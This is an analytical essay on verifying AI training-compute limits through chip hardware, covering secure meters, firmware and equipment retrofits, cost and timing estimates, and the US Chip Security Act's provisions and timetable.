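Ten sites with 5,000 chips each could share the example run. Each would perform 10^25 operations in 58 days, well short of 10^26. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists this kind of splitting between accounts, providers and clusters as an unsolved problem for workload classification.

Developers have legitimate reasons to train across several sites, such as a shortage of electricity in one place. Anyone cheating on a treaty would also have a reason to use many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore warns that verifiers may have to monitor data centres with as few as 5,000 chips.

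One defence is to restrict the connections between sites. The same study suggests groups of 128 chips with fast internal links and a slow link to the outside, which would allow inference but not ordinary distributed training. By a rough calculation, a group that sends out a million tokens a second at four bytes each needs 4 megabytes a second. The corrections for a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes in 16-bit numbers, so sending them once over that link would take almost six days.

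Newer methods of decentralised training weaken this defence. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, groups of chips exchange corrections about once every 500 steps instead of every step. If they also compress the corrections to 4 bits, one exchange over the slow link takes about a day and a half. That allows only 40 exchanges in 58 days, which would still severely limit the run, but further compression would loosen this limit. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to weaken workload attestation and limits on cluster size the most, and location checks and licences much less.

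Weight snapshots could link the sites, because the groups have to synchronize their copies of the model from time to time. Snapshots taken just after synchronization should match. An operator could make the snapshots' hashes differ by adding a little noise to the weights at each site, so the verifier would need to compare the weights themselves on trusted computers.

The verifier doesn't need to link the sites if the limit applies to everything an operator's chips do. Several owners might still contribute to one run, and Shavit suggests that an international verifier treat all of them as a single owner. Treating them this way works for random inspections but not for accounting by elimination. Ten million chips like those in the example would perform about 1.3 × 10^29 operations a year, and a 10^26 run is 0.08% of that. No verifier could account for the other 99.92% precisely enough to rule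 out such a run, so a worldwide scheme would have to rely on certificates and snapshots that connect chips to jobs.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Developers now use it heavily after the initial training on text. When presenting Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the initial training.

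Much of this compute is inference, used to generate the attempts. By the earlier estimate, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six. If the developer discards nine of every ten attempts, it performs 20 operations of generation for every six of training. A verifier who counted only the operations classified as training would miss 77% of the work, even though the classifier had labelled the chips correctly.

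The rule should therefore count inference whose output goes into training. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act already count compute used to generate synthetic training data. Certificates could support such a rule if the training job's certificate included a hash of its data and the generation job's certificate included a hash of its output. The verifier could then match the hashes and add the two jobs' compute, even if they ran on different chips or at different sites. The linked certificates would also have to cover discarded attempts, because those used compute too.

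Reinforcement learning makes partial re-runs harder. The model creates its own training data as it changes, so the verifier can't impose a random data order in advance. This gives an operator more freedom to prepare data that produces the weights it wants. The verifier would have to take a checkpoint, repeat some of the model's recorded attempts at tasks, and confirm that the checkpoint could have produced them. Baker and colleagues think that hardware randomness in inference can be controlled at low cost, which would make this check feasible.

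A trained model can often give better answers if it spends more compute on each question, so its training total becomes a less complete guide to what it can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that future agreements may have to cover inference and later stages of training as well. Secure meters would already count that work, but regulators could apply a separate limit to it only if the chips also recorded which job each operation belonged to.

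## What adding the provisions later would cost

If a government decides it needs compute accounting after the chips are already in use, the manufacturer can change their firmware, technicians can attach external equipment, or the manufacturer can add the missing circuits to its next design. Changing the firmware is cheapest and quickest, but leaves the count open to physical attack. External equipment can be better protected, but it costs far more per chip and someone has to visit every data centre to install it. New circuits give the best evidence for a few dollars a chip, but they take years to arrive and can't be added to chips already sold.

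### Firmware updates

An update would have to turn the existing performance counters into something close to a secure meter. According to a description cited by Petrie and Aarne, the GPU System Processor, a small control processor on Nvidia's chips, has full access to the rest of the GPU. New firmware there could probably read the counters, keep a running total, reject reset commands from the host computer and pass the total to the root of trust for signing. It could also write a usage log to ordinary storage. Whether it could block every way of resetting the counters depends on circuits that Nvidia doesn't describe publicly.

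The manufacturer can effectively block this route, because the chip runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Petrie and Aarne point out that several companies make components for each accelerator board, so a regulator might get help from one of the others. Such help is less useful with Nvidia, because Nvidia also makes many of the network cards that connect its GPUs.

An operator might try to avoid the new firmware by reinstalling the old version, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges the H100's protection against this probably too weak for an agreement between states. The operator could also load its own firmware and disturb the chip's supply voltage just as the boot code checks the signature, which can make the check wrongly pass on a chip without defences. Designers can make this attack harder by having the boot code repeat the check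 and compare the results, but the boot code is read-only, so an update can't add this defence.

Firmware can also do the work of some missing circuits, but this slows the chip. The H100 has no dedicated circuits to encrypt its NVLink connections to other GPUs. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all that traffic would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, which would add roughly two days to the example cluster's 58-day run. Encrypting all traffic to the chip's main memory would take about 11%. The programs doing the encryption would also need to receive their keys securely.

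Software on the host computer is another quick option. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing records of the code and data loaded for a training run, signed with keys in the server's processor and GPU. These records can support an honest developer's account of its work. But the operator can run other software that creates no record, so they do not show the chip's total compute.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a study from the think tank Center for a New American Security, recommends starting with firmware on exported chips and adding stronger hardware protection in later generations. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting essay from early 2026, estimates that basic firmware checks are achievable within months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows one to three years for firmware that makes a chip depend on renewable licences, a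 task about as difficult as producing a signed count.

The financial cost would be small. If 50 engineers worked on the firmware for two years at $400,000 a year each, the total would be $40 million, or $4 a chip for ten million chips. But every chip would need a usable device key, and the count would still be vulnerable to an operator with a good laboratory.

### Equipment outside the chip

The easiest place to add a guarantee processor is a spare slot. Petrie and Aarne note that the trays in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks have eight slots for storage drives, some of which may be empty. A card in one of these slots could read the GPU's memory through a function Nvidia already offers to other companies' devices. But the data would pass through several components, and a skilled operator might alter one of them to return false readings. In the version Petrie and Aarne examined, Nvidia's confidential-computing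 mode also blocked such reading entirely.

A replacement network card is harder to bypass, because data travelling between servers has to go through it. Current cards handle 100 gigabytes a second and contain programmable processors and encryption circuits. Amazon already installs its own cards in Nvidia's racks, so another company's card can work there. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider the network card the most promising component for outside developers to modify. Replacing it would still be expensive for large cloud companies, which have built their own network management and encryption around their existing cards.

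Network cards could add up the operations in a training run if they had a trustworthy count from each chip. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each card keeps a list of the chips that contributed to its data, with the latest count for each. It sends the list with any data, and the receiving card updates its own entries wherever the new count is higher.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the cards exchanged only a combined total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With separate entries, A would report 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. An entry takes 28 bytes, so the list for the example cluster would be only 1.4 megabytes.

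An operator might disguise the results of an earlier run as ordinary outside data. The cards could record a hash of everything that enters the cluster and require an auditor to explain it, or they could delay unexplained data. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay on unexplained data, reaching 10^27 operations through ten restarts would take at least 30 months.

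Like any guarantee processor, the cards can't count a chip's operations from its traffic alone, so they are a poor substitute for the secure meter. They are, however, a good way to combine counts from many chips.

Baker and colleagues consider two other devices that technicians could fit to existing servers. Taps would copy the traffic between chips, and sensors would measure quantities such as power. The strongest taps would need redesigned hardware beside the chip. The sensors are easier to add, but the verifier also needs a trusted cluster to test the operator's explanation of the readings. At $30,000 a chip, a trusted cluster of 1,000 example chips would cost $30 million, not including the building and its security.

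#### Enclosures and repairs

Outside equipment and its connections to the chip need protection from the operator. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data-centre chips would take two to ten person-years of work, with a usable design ready for deployment in one to three years. A large enclosure is quicker to design than a small one because it doesn't have to fit tightly around a particular chip. For example, an enclosure around a whole rack could follow the published dimensions of Nvidia's racks.

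But a larger enclosure contains more parts that can fail. At the fault rate Meta reported for its Llama 3 training, a rack of 72 GPUs would have about 6.5 GPU or memory faults a year. If we assume that a quarter of these faults require a new GPU, the rack would lose about five GPUs in three years. The operator could seal five spares inside at the start, which would require 7% more chips. Petrie and Aarne note that spares suit racks in which all the chips connect through central switches. In a grid, such as the one Google uses for its own AI chips, a dead chip disrupts the routes between the others.

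Petrie and Aarne also give a rough guide to the extra cost AI developers might tolerate: 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances ($300 to $600 for a $30,000 chip), 5% to satisfy a regulation ($1,500), and 20% if national leaders or company heads strongly support the scheme ($6,000). The spare GPUs alone would exceed the 5% limit.

#### Development and installation

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a major effort to develop the guarantee processor, the enclosure and the software for checking workloads would cost $10 million to $100 million. The individual tasks they list add up to about 40 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the parts. Spread over ten million chips, $100 million comes to $10 a chip.

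Actual spending has been much lower. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month, but none were active by early 2026. The essay also mentions two companies working on related hardware, but gives no prices for either. TamperSec is developing physical protection that technicians could fit to existing servers, and Earendil is working on a device that destroys the hardware when someone tampers with it.

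Installation would probably cost more than development. Ten million chips fill 1.25 million eight-GPU servers. If each server took four hours of work, the job would take five million hours, or a year's work for 2,500 technicians. At $100 an hour, labor would cost $500 million, or $50 a chip, before the price of the equipment.

Installing the provisions after manufacture also gives an operator a chance to divert chips before technicians reach them. A circuit in the chip's design avoids this problem because the factory makes it as part of every chip.

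Inspections are cheap by comparison. If an inspector costs $250,000 a year and checks 1,000 chips, each check costs $250. At that rate, the 232,000 yearly inspections in Shavit's worldwide scheme would cost $58 million. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access, where a government allows it, can often make up for missing technology.

### New silicon

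O'Gara and colleagues expect that significant changes to AI chip designs could take several years to reach production, so they call retrofits "especially valuable". Petrie and Aarne cite reports that major changes to Nvidia's designs take about three years from start to finished product. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* notes that Nvidia introduces a new data-centre architecture every one to two years. If each design takes three years and a new architecture comes out every year, about three generations are in development at once, so a requirement issued today could easily miss the next two.

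Petrie designed the security blocks with standard circuit components that existing factories can make, so manufacturing technology is not the main cause of the wait. Most of the work is connecting the meter to every arithmetic circuit, protecting its path to the root of trust and testing that an operator can't get around it. Each company also has to do this work for its own chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have started designing AI chips, so a change to Nvidia's designs would no longer cover the whole market.

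Chipmakers don't publish the cost of such changes, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose adding the provisions early in a chip's design costs $50 million. Adding them to a finished design would cost $200 million, because engineers would have to repeat their tests and order new masks, the templates that print the circuits on silicon. If the company sells ten million of the chips, the provisions would cost $5 a chip if added early and $20 if added late, both below 0.1% of the chip's price.

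Delaying a chip costs far more than the engineering. A company that sells five million chips a year at $30,000 each takes in $150 billion, so a late change that held up the product by three months would postpone $37.5 billion of sales. The company would sensibly put the provisions into a later chip and keep selling the old design in the meantime.

### Published timetables

CNAS estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years of technical work, mainly on protection against tampering, because it considers many of the other functions already present on current chips. This isn't a forecast for a secure meter specifically. Ansari, citing the same study, adds another four years for the new chips to become widespread enough, which makes 5.5 to 8 years in total.

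Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range by another method. They allow one to four years to change all the leading designs, then add 2.7 to 3.9 years for a new generation of chips to replace the old one in frontier development. The second estimate is based on Nvidia sales data from the research institute Epoch AI.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It still concludes that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes relies on installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres.

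| Source | Change | Estimated time | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS and Ansari | Hardened chips, then wide use | 5.5 to 8 years | Leading chip companies do the work |
| Petrie and Aarne | Firmware or retrofitted equipment | 2 to 4 years | A well-funded project and easy integration |
| Petrie and Aarne | New silicon that displaces old chips at the frontier | 3.7 to 7.9 years | The chipmaker is already working on it, and sales keep growing |
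| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Secure processor and enclosure on existing chips | 1 to 3 years | Political will like that in the US after the 9/11 attacks |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | New chips, including the time to fill the stock | 2 to 5 years | The same political will |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Verification hardware in data centres | "Within a few years" | Serious effort by states |
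| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | Retrofitted tamper-evident equipment | 3 to 8 years from early 2026 | Substantial funding and help from chipmakers |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | Tamper-proof chips in all major data centres | 6 to 12 years from early 2026 | The same, plus replacement of the old chips |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the shortest estimates with the strongest warnings, calling its assumptions "very optimistic" and expressing low confidence in most of its figures. The estimates are also not fully independent, because Onni Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS study and the one with Petrie, and the forecasting essay starts from CNAS's figures. A government planning under ordinary conditions should expect new silicon to take five to eight years. It could reasonably hope for retrofits in two to four years, counted from when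 someone funds the work.

### How fast the installed stock turns over

The time that new chips need to become widespread depends mostly on growth. Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months, which is a factor of 2.3 a year. If total compute grows by a factor g each year and nobody retires any chips, the share of compute on chips made before the change is

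share after t years = g^(−t)

The table also includes a faster and a slower case, both assumed. The faster case is a factor of 3.3 a year, which means doubling every seven months. The slower case, a factor of 1.5, might apply if data centres ran short of electricity, which Petrie and Aarne think could slow the trend after 2030.

| Years after all new chips have the provisions | g = 1.5 | g = 2.3 | g = 3.3 |
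|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 43% | 30% |
| 2 | 44% | 19% | 9% |
| 3 | 30% | 8% | 3% |
| 4 | 20% | 4% | 1% |

Retiring old chips changes the early figures only a little. If every chip left service after exactly five years, the share of compute without the provisions at g = 2.3 would be 6.8% after three years instead of 8.2%. A slow changeover matters more. If half the compute sold in the first year still lacked the provisions, the three-year share would rise from 8.2% to about 14%.

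The model starts when the new chips go on sale. Between the government's decision and that date, factories keep producing the old kind while designers work on the new one. At g = 2.3, each year of delay makes the stock 2.3 times as large, so a stock equal to ten million example chips grows to the equivalent of 122 million in three years, all without the provisions. O'Gara and colleagues warn about this growing pool of chips, which are harder to govern.

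### Why a small share can still be dangerous

Ten million example chips working together at 40% utilisation perform 4 × 10^21 operations a second. They would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^21) = 25,000 seconds

or about seven hours. Four years after the change, those chips would hold only 4% of the world's compute, but they could still complete the run just as fast.

No operator is likely to control all ten million chips, but far fewer would be enough for a violation. The table shows how long a run of 10^26 FLOP would take on the chips that a retrofit programme failed to reach.

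| Chips missed | Share of the ten million | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 2.9 days |
| 100,000 | 1% | 29 days |
| 50,000 | 0.5% | 58 days |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9.5 months |

A programme that reached 99% of the chips could still leave enough for a large run every month. The operator would have to gather the remaining chips, connect them and supply about 70 megawatts for every 100,000. That is difficult for a smuggler but manageable for a state that already owns the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends that governments start tracking existing chips now and encourage owners of small numbers of chips to move them into large data centres.

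How much the old chips matter depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. Suppose it aims to restrain the most advanced models, and the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year. After three years, the largest run would take 6.4 × 10^27 operations, and 50,000 old chips would need ten years to complete it. In that case, the old chips' share of total compute is a reasonable guide to the danger they pose.

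If the rule aims to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach, the old chips become more of a threat over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. At that rate, a capability that once took 10^26 operations would take 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, and the same 50,000 chips could reach it in about two days.

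Governments could also buy up and destroy old chips. Assuming a four-year-old chip sells for a tenth of its original price, ten million of them would cost $30 billion. A retrofit at $1,500 a chip would cost half as much but give the verifier weaker evidence than new silicon would. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* suggests that scrapping may be the only choice if a rule requires strong guarantees for nearly all AI hardware. A cheaper measure is to ban further production of chips without the provisions, which would at least stop their number from growing.

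### When early provision pays

A simple rule compares the certain cost of adding the provisions now with the expected cost of having to do it later:

c × N < p × (R + D)

Here c is the cost of the provisions per chip, and N is the number of chips sold before a later redesign could take effect. The probability that accounting will become necessary is p. R is the retrofit cost that the early provisions would avoid, and D is the cost of the delay. Adding the provisions early is worthwhile if the left side is smaller.

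All the values in the table are assumptions. The retrofit costs are 1% and 5% of a $30,000 chip. The delay cost in the high case equals the price of replacing the chips that nobody can retrofit in time, about one in thirty.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold, N | 10 million | 10 million |
| Probability of later need, p | 5% | 40% |
| Retrofit cost avoided, R | $3 billion ($300 a chip) | $15 billion ($1,500 a chip) |
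| Cost of delay, D | $0 | $10 billion |
| Expected later cost, p × (R + D) | $150 million | $10 billion |
| Highest worthwhile cost per chip | $15 | $1,000 |

A basic package might consist of secure meters, fuses, a protected connection to the root of trust and a small memory beside the chip. Assuming $5 a chip for design work, $3 for silicon and $2 for the memory, the package would cost $10 a chip and be worth adding even in the low case. A tamper-responding enclosure, at an assumed $500 a chip, would be far from worth its cost in the low case but easily worth it in the high case. The rule therefore favours adding the basic package early, while the decision on enclosures depends on how likely a demanding treaty is.

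The basic package is only narrowly worthwhile in the low case, and the rule used so far assumes that provisions built now will suit the later requirement. They may not, since O'Gara and colleagues expect both chip designs and training methods to keep changing. If the chance of a good match is only one half, the expected saving also halves, and the most worth spending in the low case drops from $15 to $7.50, which is less than the package's $10 cost. The package would be worthwhile again if the probability of later need were above 6.7% instead of 5%. Separate totals for each number format would improve the odds of a match.

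Ansari offers a counterargument. Governments can impose requirements on nearly all advanced chips today because a handful of companies make them. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last, and that new hardware could take about as long to arrive as governments have to act. If China or another country builds its own advanced factories first, a later requirement would reach fewer chips. That loss belongs in D, which the low case sets to zero.

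The rule also leaves out that the chipmaker pays for the provisions immediately, while governments would get most of any later benefit. CNAS proposes that the US Commerce Department promise chipmakers better access to export markets in return for specified security features. If better access raised sales by 1% at a company that sells $150 billion a year, the company would take in another $1.5 billion a year. A $10 package on five million chips a year would cost it $50 million.

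### Which route can supply each provision

A retrofit may have to combine several routes. The table applies to chips that already have a device key and performance counters, such as the H100.

| Provision | Firmware update | Equipment outside the chip | What still needs new silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device key and root of trust | Can put an unused key to work but can't create a protected one | A separate security chip can sign, but the operator may move it to another GPU | A key inside an AI chip that has none |
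| Secure meter | Partly, if firmware can block resets of the existing counters | Only estimates, from power, traffic or programs | A direct count that software can't reset |
| Monotonic counter | A very coarse one, if the chip has spare fuses | Yes, if the chip's total reaches the protected memory unaltered | Enough fuses on the die for a dependable minimum |
| Usage log | Yes, but the count of records needs protected memory | Yes | Nothing |
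| Secure clock | Rough checks between existing clocks | Yes, in a sealed box that pings the chips | A clock for chips that must stop by themselves on a date |
| Workload attestation | Partly, through signed records of programs and data | Partly, through network cards, taps and re-runs on trusted clusters | A protected link between each job and the meter |
| Encrypted links between chips | Possible, with some loss of speed | Yes between servers, through the network card | Full-speed encryption inside a server or rack |
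| Tamper evidence | No | Yes, with seals, cameras or an enclosure | Nothing, if inspectors can visit |
| Tamper response | No | Yes, with an enclosure that erases keys or disables the board | Sensors and a means of self-disablement inside the chip |

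## What the pending US bill permits, and the dispute over requiring more at the start

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress on tracking exported AI chips, would let the US Commerce Department require stronger security features later. The bill is meant to stop smuggling, so a regulator would have to use it beyond that purpose to count computation. Under a House amendment from June 2026, the later features are optional, apply only to chips abroad, and could take four years or more to become compulsory.

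### The bill's status in December 2026

Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, as Bill Huizenga's office announced in *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*. Huizenga, a Michigan Republican and the bill's House sponsor, has twice drafted amendments to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

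In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, a news item from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate's package of changes to the NDAA would include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one the measures needed and that the text could be released within days.

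Congress had not released the final wording by 4 December. The provisions described here come from Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, and negotiators may have changed them since.

### What would satisfy the first rule

Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports or transfers abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern. Commerce could choose among these options and vary its choice by region and by company:

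- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable
- pings from a trusted landmark server, answered by secure software or firmware
- any other mechanism that shows with "significant confidence" that the chip has not been diverted.

The bill introduced in May 2025, as reproduced by congress.wiki, defined the mechanism only in general terms and didn't list audits or attestations. Listing them makes compliance easier, but audits and attestations don't use the chip's device key, so they do little to prepare for signed compute reports.

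The audits may also be weak. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, and that an operator who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The same problem would undermine the sampling of tamper seals.

The first rule could not require secure meters, because it may use only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect, and no working prototype of an on-chip meter seems to exist. The committee's March text, which Rehman quotes, called for verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment calls for verification to the extent consistent with the Commerce Department's recommendations, so the department would largely decide how strict the first rule is.

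### What Congress would not be ordering

Huizenga's June amendment lists several things that nobody may read it as directing Commerce to do. Three affect compute accounting.

One is to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. This clause doesn't forbid such a mechanism or mention meters. Another clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export-control law. But a chipmaker's lawyer could cite the hardware clause as a sign that Congress did not want new circuits.

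Another is to require anything that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. That would include Petrie's security blocks, which stop the chip when its allowance runs out, and might include a plain meter that halts the arithmetic circuits when its memory stops accepting writes. A meter that only reported the fault would avoid the objection, but an operator could then block the writes, and part of the count would be lost, leaving the verifier with only the fault report.

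The third, and the most serious for accounting, is to apply any requirement to chips in the United States. American companies train many of the largest models at home, so a limit on their training runs would need a different law. A rival state would also learn nothing about American compliance with a treaty. A chipmaker would probably sell the same design in both markets, so domestic chips would contain the meter too, but this law would give nobody the power to make their owners use it.

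### Optional enhancements

The bill calls later additions "enhancements". They were stronger in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft from August 2025.

| | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to act | Commerce must require any enhancement it identifies | Commerce may require an enhancement it considers appropriate |
| Time limit | Two years after the assessment | Two years after the assessment |
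| Permitted aims | Export-control compliance, detection of diverted chips and smugglers, and any national security or foreign policy objective | Export-control compliance, detection of diverted chips and smugglers, US technology leadership, orderly implementation and industry feedback |
| Chips affected | Any covered chip, with no stated exception for those in the United States | Covered chips when a company exports or transfers them abroad |

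The August draft would have let a Commerce secretary decide that counting training compute served national security and identify a secure meter as an enhancement. The secretary would then have had to require the meter. Under the June amendment, the secretary would have to connect the meter to one of the narrower aims, and could still decide not to require it.

Export-control compliance is the most promising connection. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a rule that Commerce announced on 16 November 2026. Overseas data centres need a US licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. The usual export formula multiplies peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by bit length. If the rule uses this formula, the example chip scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 points,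 and the limit is 750 chips. At 40% utilisation, 750 chips perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, just under the European threshold of 10^25.

That rule limits how much capacity a customer can rent, so Commerce doesn't need a meter to enforce it. But if a future licence let a customer use more chips provided that it performed no more than 10^25 operations a year, exceeding the limit would violate export-control law, and a meter would help detect the violation. Commerce could then defend the meter as an enhancement. This would require two new decisions, one to write computation limits into licences and another to require the hardware, and it still wouldn't apply to chips in the United States.

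The bill could help accounting in less direct ways. Commerce may keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and may demand "essential information" about its security mechanism. If that included the public half of the device key, the record could serve as the register required for signed reports. Companies may also have to report evidence of tampering. Each assessment must estimate the cost of defeating the protections at scale, which would be useful to anyone designing tamper protection for a meter.

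Commerce would also have to develop incentives for companies to adopt the enhancements it identifies, and could recommend looser export limits for chips that include them. A chipmaker might therefore add a meter voluntarily to gain easier access to foreign markets.

### The timetable

The table assumes that the law takes effect on 31 December 2026 and that Commerce uses all the time allowed.

| Step | Time after enactment | Latest date |
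|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports on possible mechanisms | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes a rule | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| The first mechanisms become compulsory | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce completes its first assessment of enhancements | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Commerce may require enhancements from that assessment | Up to 4 years | December 2030 |
| Commerce completes its last yearly assessment | 5 years | December 2031 |
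| Commerce may require enhancements from the last assessment | Up to 7 years | December 2033 |

These are upper limits, and Rehman urges Commerce to move much faster. A major change to a chip's design takes about three years, which adds to the delay. For chips with meters to go on sale in December 2030, engineers would have to start in December 2027, a year before Commerce has to finish its first assessment. If the company waited for a binding requirement in December 2030, the new chips might not appear until the end of 2033.

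Owners would keep installing chips without meters in the meantime. So although the bill allows later additions, its timetable suits firmware and external equipment better than new circuits. Commerce could shorten the wait by naming the meter as a likely enhancement in its first report, which is due within 210 days. Designers would then have more than three years' warning before December 2030.

### The argument for early provision

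O'Gara and colleagues, and Petrie and the other designers of FlexHEG, give the main reasons for adding hardware provisions before anyone has agreed on an accounting rule. Changing silicon is slow, and the number of chips without the changes keeps growing. Provisions also keep the option of compute accounting open without forcing anyone to use it. The FlexHEG designers want general-purpose security hardware whose rules can be changed through updates, because a negotiator in 2026 can't know what an agreement in 2032 will limit.

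Critics can reply that building in the option would make compute accounting politically easier to impose. Today, a government that wants to count computation has to persuade companies to redesign their chips and then wait years for the result. If every chip already contained a meter, the government would only have to order firms to switch it on. Supporters want the hardware included early for this reason, but a cloud company may prefer to keep the obstacles, especially if it trusts the present government more than the next one.

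This is a fair concern, and a promise from today's officials would not address it, because their successors could break that promise. A technical limit on who can activate the meter would address it better, but would also make the option harder to use.

### The promise that a location check can't see workloads

Lawmakers have presented the bill as a narrow measure. Senator Elizabeth Warren, whom Faisal quotes, wants each exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Representative Moolenaar, in Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*, describes the bill as protection against theft. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, points out that the Trump administration, in its AI plan, also tells officials to explore location verification.

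Supporters can truthfully tell a chip's owner that a ping reveals a rough distance and nothing about the data or the work. A meter would complicate that promise, because even one total a day shows how busy the owner's chips are, which a competitor could use to estimate demand. A certificate for each job reveals much more. Some members of the coalition that voted 42–0 against smuggling might not support monitoring computation.

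Faisal reports that in 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove the Gain AI Act, another export measure, from the defence bill. Supporters of location checks could reasonably fear that demanding meters would lead to the defeat of their whole bill.

One response is to separate what a chip contains from what it reports. If a chip had a meter but its location replies included no operation count, the promise about the ping would still be true. But supporters would have to avoid saying that the chip can't measure its own use. If they said it and an engineer later found the meter, buyers would have good reason to doubt the promise about location too.

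The argument for requiring only location checks in the first rule is therefore strong, but it is a weaker reason to keep meters out of the chips, because Congress could leave meters out of the bill and let the Commerce Department encourage them through export licences.

### Feasibility and cost

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him otherwise. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview, quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology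 Review asked for confirmation.

The claim that chipmakers can't track location is now hard to defend. Foster's account would be weak evidence by itself, but Nvidia has since decided to make overseas neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence, which helps track GPUs. The company has also changed its position on smuggling. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of it, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*, but by December 2026 he was telling senators that it was happening.

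The same objection applies more strongly to secure meters. Engineers know how to build counters, but nobody has shown that one can cover every arithmetic circuit on a leading AI chip and withstand attack by the chip's owner. Requiring a meter in the next generation of chips could therefore lock in a poor design. That risk is a reason to build and attack prototypes soon, and the June amendment would let Commerce support research on enhancements. It gives little reason to wait for an accounting rule, because testing would then begin when regulators already needed the results.

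The cost depends on what the rule requires. A basic package at the assumed $10 a chip would add about 0.03% to a $30,000 price, while a tamper-responding enclosure would cost far more. Companies also worry that buyers will turn to foreign chips without these features. The June amendment includes a yearly study of foreign competitors and a waiver to address this concern. To use the waiver, Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and conflicted with national security interests, and that its other export powers had not solved the problem. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice.

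### Back doors and Chinese suspicion

Nvidia's main objection in principle is security. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that GPUs should have no kill switches or back doors because any such built-in control would give hackers a single point to attack. He contrasted these controls with optional software that the owner installs and can turn off.

This is a serious argument against a remote off-switch. If one organisation could stop every chip, a thief who stole that organisation's key could shut down all 50,000 chips in the example cluster at once. A meter is less dangerous because it only counts. A thief who stole a chip's device key could forge that chip's totals, but could not use the key to stop the chip or read a customer's data. The meter still adds circuits and firmware beside the root of trust, though, and a flaw in them might expose more than the count.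 Outside engineers would therefore need to examine the design even if nobody switched the meter on.

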